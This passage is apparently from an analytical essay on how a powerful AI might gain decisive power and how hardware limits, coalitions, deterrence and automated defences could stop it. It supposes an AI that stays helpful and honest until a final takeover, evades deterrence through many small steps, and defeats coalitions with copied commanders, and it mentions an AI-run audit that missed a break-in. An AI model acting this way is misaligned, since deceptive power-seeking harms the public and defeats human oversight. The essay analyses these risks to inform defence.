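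Barak and Edelman apply this limit to AI that improves itself. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, an AI can't improve for long just by rewriting its own code, and has to acquire more hardware. But better software can make up for some of the hardware. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months.

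Energy limits how many copies of an AI can run. Karnofsky's example had 300 million copies, each running at 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A powerful AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ per second and uses roughly a kilowatt, including cooling. Even at perfect efficiency, the copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. That many machines would be hard to hide, and opponents could cut off their electricity.

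These limits cost nothing to introduce, but they slow defenders who need to replace damaged equipment. Better robots could weaken the limits over time. The limits also do little to protect anything an AI can already reach through a network, such as bank accounts or the cloud servers that attackers have used with stolen keys.

### Coalitions against the leader

The strongest competitor can lose if the others unite. Napoleon's armies moved and fought faster than most of their opponents, and by 1809 he had defeated or outlasted five coalitions. In the summer of 1813, the sixth coalition agreed at Trachenberg in Silesia that any army that met Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his subordinates. Napoleon won at Dresden in August, but the allies beat his subordinates four times in about two weeks. In October they brought their armies together at Leipzig and defeated him.

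The allies did this without becoming as good as Napoleon, which is encouraging for slower opponents. But their plan worked because he could only be in one place. An AI could put a copy of its best commander in charge of every army, so opponents who retreated from one copy would face another.

A coalition works best when the leader's advantage is too small to make up for being outnumbered. Suppose the leader has 30% of the world's strength and seven others have 10% each. Any four of them are stronger than the leader. If each has an independent 70% chance of joining a coalition against the leader, the chance that at least four join is about 87%. If the leader's promises and threats cut each one's chance to 30%, that figure falls to about 13%. Deciding whom to bribe or threaten takes strategy, so even a very fast leader would need to be good at diplomacy.

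Members of a coalition have to share secrets, agree on aims and wait for one another, which makes the group slower than its fastest member. Coalitions also need a visible opponent. An AI that was helpful and honest until the last moment, as Karnofsky imagines, would give nobody a reason to unite against it.

### Deterrence and small steps

Barak and Edelman point out that much of AI safety research tries to give AI good aims, on the assumption that powerful systems would be impossible to stop or deter. They doubt this, and cite mutual assured destruction between the United States and Russia as an example of deterrence.

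Nuclear weapons can deter a much faster opponent because their owner can retaliate without winning the fight, as long as enough of the weapons survive an attack and there is still a way to order their use. This makes deterrence strong against an open attack by a country with better execution, but it carries a permanent risk of nuclear war by mistake.

Nuclear deterrence is much weaker against many small wins. No sensible government would start a nuclear war over a lost contract or a hacked ministry. The United States responded even to the NotPetya attack with only sanctions and criminal charges. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this problem to a child who has been told not to go in the water and goes in a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth punishing. An AI with a large execution advantage could take thousands of such steps in many countries at once.

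*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries warn they might sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. This threat is smaller than a nuclear one and easier to believe. But a country would have to discover a dangerous project in time, and bombing one on mistaken evidence could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

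### Handing the defence to machines

Some of these defences are slow by design. But against a very fast opponent, having tools as good as the opponent's only helps if they can act without waiting for people, and defenders who allow this become dependent on their own machines.

Anthropic already depends on AI to check AI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of the company's models' work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 working years. The review found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but an earlier AI-run search had missed the records that contained one of those break-ins, and Claude was also the model under investigation.

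A defensive system can also become a target. According to Coker, Microsoft wants defenders to use AI to match attackers' speed, but warns that an attacker who takes over an AI agent gains the trust other systems place in it. Letting a defensive agent do more therefore increases what an attacker gains by capturing it.

Fast defences can cause harm without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many companies had to repair their machines by hand. It had sent the update to everyone quickly because customers wanted prompt protection against new threats.

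People may also become less useful as partners to AI. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, and suspect that the human would now add nothing. If long-range planning has diminishing returns, human leaders could remain useful for longer in business and politics than in chess, but only if they decide quickly enough for their decisions to matter.

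A country that handed its whole defence to machines might stop an outside AI from gaining decisive power but still lose control to its own systems, as accounts of gradual disempowerment describe. The risk is smaller when a machine can take only limited actions that people can easily reverse. Letting a program disconnect a suspicious laptop for an hour requires far less trust than letting one decide whether five missiles on a radar screen are real.
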